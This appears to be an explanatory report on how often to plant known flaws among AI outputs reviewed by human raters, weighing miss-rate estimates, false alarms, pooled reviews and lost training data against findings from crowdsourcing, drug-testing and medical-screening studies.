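Careless raters are easier to identify because they differ so much from the others. Suppose a careful rater misses 30% of planted flaws and a careless one misses 80%. If the tester plants ten flaws and flags anyone who misses at least six, they will catch 97% of careless raters and wrongly flag 5% of careful ones. A 10-point shift in miss rates hardly matters when the two groups are 50 points apart. But if only one rater in 20 is careless, about half of the people flagged will be careful, so it is sensible to give them more tests before dismissing anyone.

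Testers can plant those ten flaws early and then plant fewer. In *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) found that most people who hired online workers instead made a fixed 10 to 30% of everyone's tasks known-answer questions. They call this practice arbitrary and wasteful. They propose a program that decides at each step whether to test a worker, assign ordinary work or replace the worker. They assume that workers are either skillful or unskillful, and that any worker may quit or start guessing.

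The program gains 1 point for each correct answer and loses points for each wrong one. The person hiring sets the penalty so that a worker with exactly the required accuracy averages zero points. For a required accuracy of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. In experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the program gained up to 111% more than common fixed policies.

The program's model assumes that the number of tests doesn't affect a worker's accuracy. If raters miss more flaws when flaws are rare, someone who did well in the dense early tests could get worse because the tests became sparse, and the program might misclassify this as a lapse in effort. Raters may also actually reduce their effort when pay depends on the tests, as the payment model of Liu and colleagues predicts.

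### Keeping raters alert

If the aim is to make raters more vigilant, the benefit is the drop in their miss rate, and the planting has to be permanent. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, students found 76% of the targets in ordinary images when the task included planted targets, and 68% when it did not. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

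Under the borrowed curve, planting flaws benefits the developer only slightly. Without planted flaws, the team's 10,000 reviews would include 100 natural flaws, and the raters would catch 70. With a seeding rate of 5%, only 9,500 reviews would cover ordinary outputs, and the raters would catch about 74 of the 95 natural flaws in them.

False alarms could easily outweigh those four extra catches. Suppose raters start with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and planting makes them readier to report flaws but no better at detecting them. In the standard model with two bell curves, their false-alarm rate would rise to about 8%, and they would report about 780 sound outputs as flawed, up from 495. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students were looking for one or two well-defined letters. A developer should therefore measure false alarms before adopting permanent planting.

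### Pooling reviews and comparing two rates

Combining results across raters lets a tester plant flaws rarely and still collect enough of them. It can also improve the estimate of one rater's miss rate. If the raters' true miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, using the team's result from 1% seeding to estimate any one rater's miss rate gives a total error of about 11 points, slightly better than the 12 points from a separate 500-review test of that rater at the best seeding rate. Pooling one rater's results over 20 months would also provide 10,000 reviews, but the rater's skill might change during that time.

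To measure the size of the shift, which pooling doesn't reveal, the tester can randomly assign raters to two seeding rates and compare their miss rates. Suppose the team does 8,000 reviews at 3% and 2,000 at 20%, which gives 240 and 400 planted flaws. Under the borrowed curve, the expected miss rates are 23.5% and 16.2%. The difference is about 7 points, with a 95% margin of error of 6.5 points, so even 10,000 reviews would barely establish that a shift exists.

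The tester can then extend the straight line through the two results down to the natural prevalence of 1%. That estimate would have a standard error of about 5.8 points, slightly worse than the 5.5 points from planting at 1% throughout, and would require more than six times as many planted flaws.

The advantage of two rates grows with more data. With 40,000 reviews, the error would fall to 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 points for the best single rate, which would then be about 0.6%. The tester also wouldn't have to assume a value for the shift, but the method still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the normal quantile actually changed evenly with each percentage point of prevalence, the estimate would be nearly 5 points too high.

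Differences between raters are another problem, because in a team of 20, only four would do the 2,000 reviews at 20%. With the same spread of skill, their average would have a standard error of 5 points, which could hide or exaggerate the shift. It is better for every rater to do 400 reviews at 3% and 100 at 20%, in random order, so that each rater's results at the two rates can be compared.

The tester also needs a break between the two blocks, and should discard the first reviews after a change, because raters may carry their old criterion into the new block. How long this carryover lasts is unclear. Studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) found that the effect of a high-prevalence block wears off over a few dozen images, but in the skin-lesion experiment it lasted through a gap of more than a day when people had received feedback.

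### Planting sound outputs and varying the flaws

Adding outputs that experts have confirmed as sound lets the tester measure false alarms without raising prevalence. With 100 such outputs and five false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 2 to 11%. In a test with two seeding rates, including sound outputs in both blocks would show whether raters caught more flaws in one block only because they flagged more outputs overall. The sound outputs also make the tests harder to exploit, because a rater who recognizes a planted item still doesn't know whether it contains a flaw.

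The US Department of Transportation (DOT) used to require large employers to check drug-testing laboratories with such a mix. Employers sent "blind" specimens, which had known contents, along with employees' specimens. DOT's *Subpart F* set the number at 1% of the specimens sent to each laboratory, up to 50 per quarter. Under the version published by DOT (2013), about 75% of the blind specimens had to be negative, 15% positive for drugs, and 10% adulterated or substituted. The rule no longer appears in the contents of DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2026).

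The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets a higher rate for federal agencies' testing programs. Its *Subpart J Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency* requires at least 3% blind samples, again with about 75% negative. At that minimum, fewer than 1% of all samples would be planted positives. DOT's cap also made the share fall as volume grew. An employer that sent one laboratory 10,000 specimens in a quarter had to include only 50 blind ones, or 0.5%. The formula also lowers the share as volume grows, but it keeps increasing the number of planted items.

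To keep raters alert, the variety of planted flaws matters as much as their number. Chen and Howe describe a baggage search in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of images but did not help people find guns that appeared in 1%. In another search, a common tool did help people find a rare tool. The common items apparently have to resemble the rare ones. Each kind of flaw may need only a modest share of the planted flaws, since the students tested by Becker and colleagues improved even on a letter that made up 20% of the planted targets.

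Variety also makes tests harder to recognize. In an extreme case described by Bragg and colleagues, workers identify all the test questions and write software that answers those correctly and all other questions at random.

To estimate the miss rate, the tester should match the mix of planted flaw types to the natural mix as closely as possible, unless they weight the results by type.

### The cost in lost training data

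At a seeding rate of 20%, 2,000 of the team's 10,000 reviews would produce no training data, though the developer would still pay for them. Replacing them at the same seeding rate would require another 2,500 reviews. The tester would also have to write up to 2,000 different flaws. At 1%, the team would lose only 100 reviews, and the tester would need at most 100 flaws.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculate how many known-answer items are worth this loss. In their simplest model, workers estimate quantities such as prices, and each worker tends to guess too high or too low by a fixed amount. The known-answer items measure that bias so that the analyst can subtract it from the worker's other answers. If a worker answers $\ell$ items, of which $k$ have known answers, the squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

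$$\frac{1}{\ell - k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

More known-answer items measure the bias better but leave fewer answers to combine. The best number is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$ for a worker who does $\ell$ reviews, or about 22 for 500 reviews. That rate of 4.5% is close to the 6% calculated for one rater, but only by coincidence, because the square-root rule accounts only for lost work and the 6% only for prevalence. A tester who cared about both would plant at a somewhat lower rate than either calculation suggests.

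Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the best number is lower still when the analyst also scores workers by their agreement with one another. This method can fail badly if its statistical model is wrong. In one simulation, the model wrongly assumed that workers had no bias, and the best number rose to almost half of all items. Raters of AI outputs who share a blind spot could cause a similar failure.

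Instead of having raters review planted flaws, a team could use that time to get second opinions on ordinary outputs. Chen and Howe compared these two uses in a simulated screening task with targets in 4% of images. In one version, two people independently searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised prevalence to 44%. A reviewer then checked that person's reports, and a second reviewer checked any that the first had rejected.

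In the second experiment, which used blurred discs resembling tumors, planting increased both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Only 14 people did the initial searches, so a modest benefit is still possible. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial, but after these results they recommended against it.
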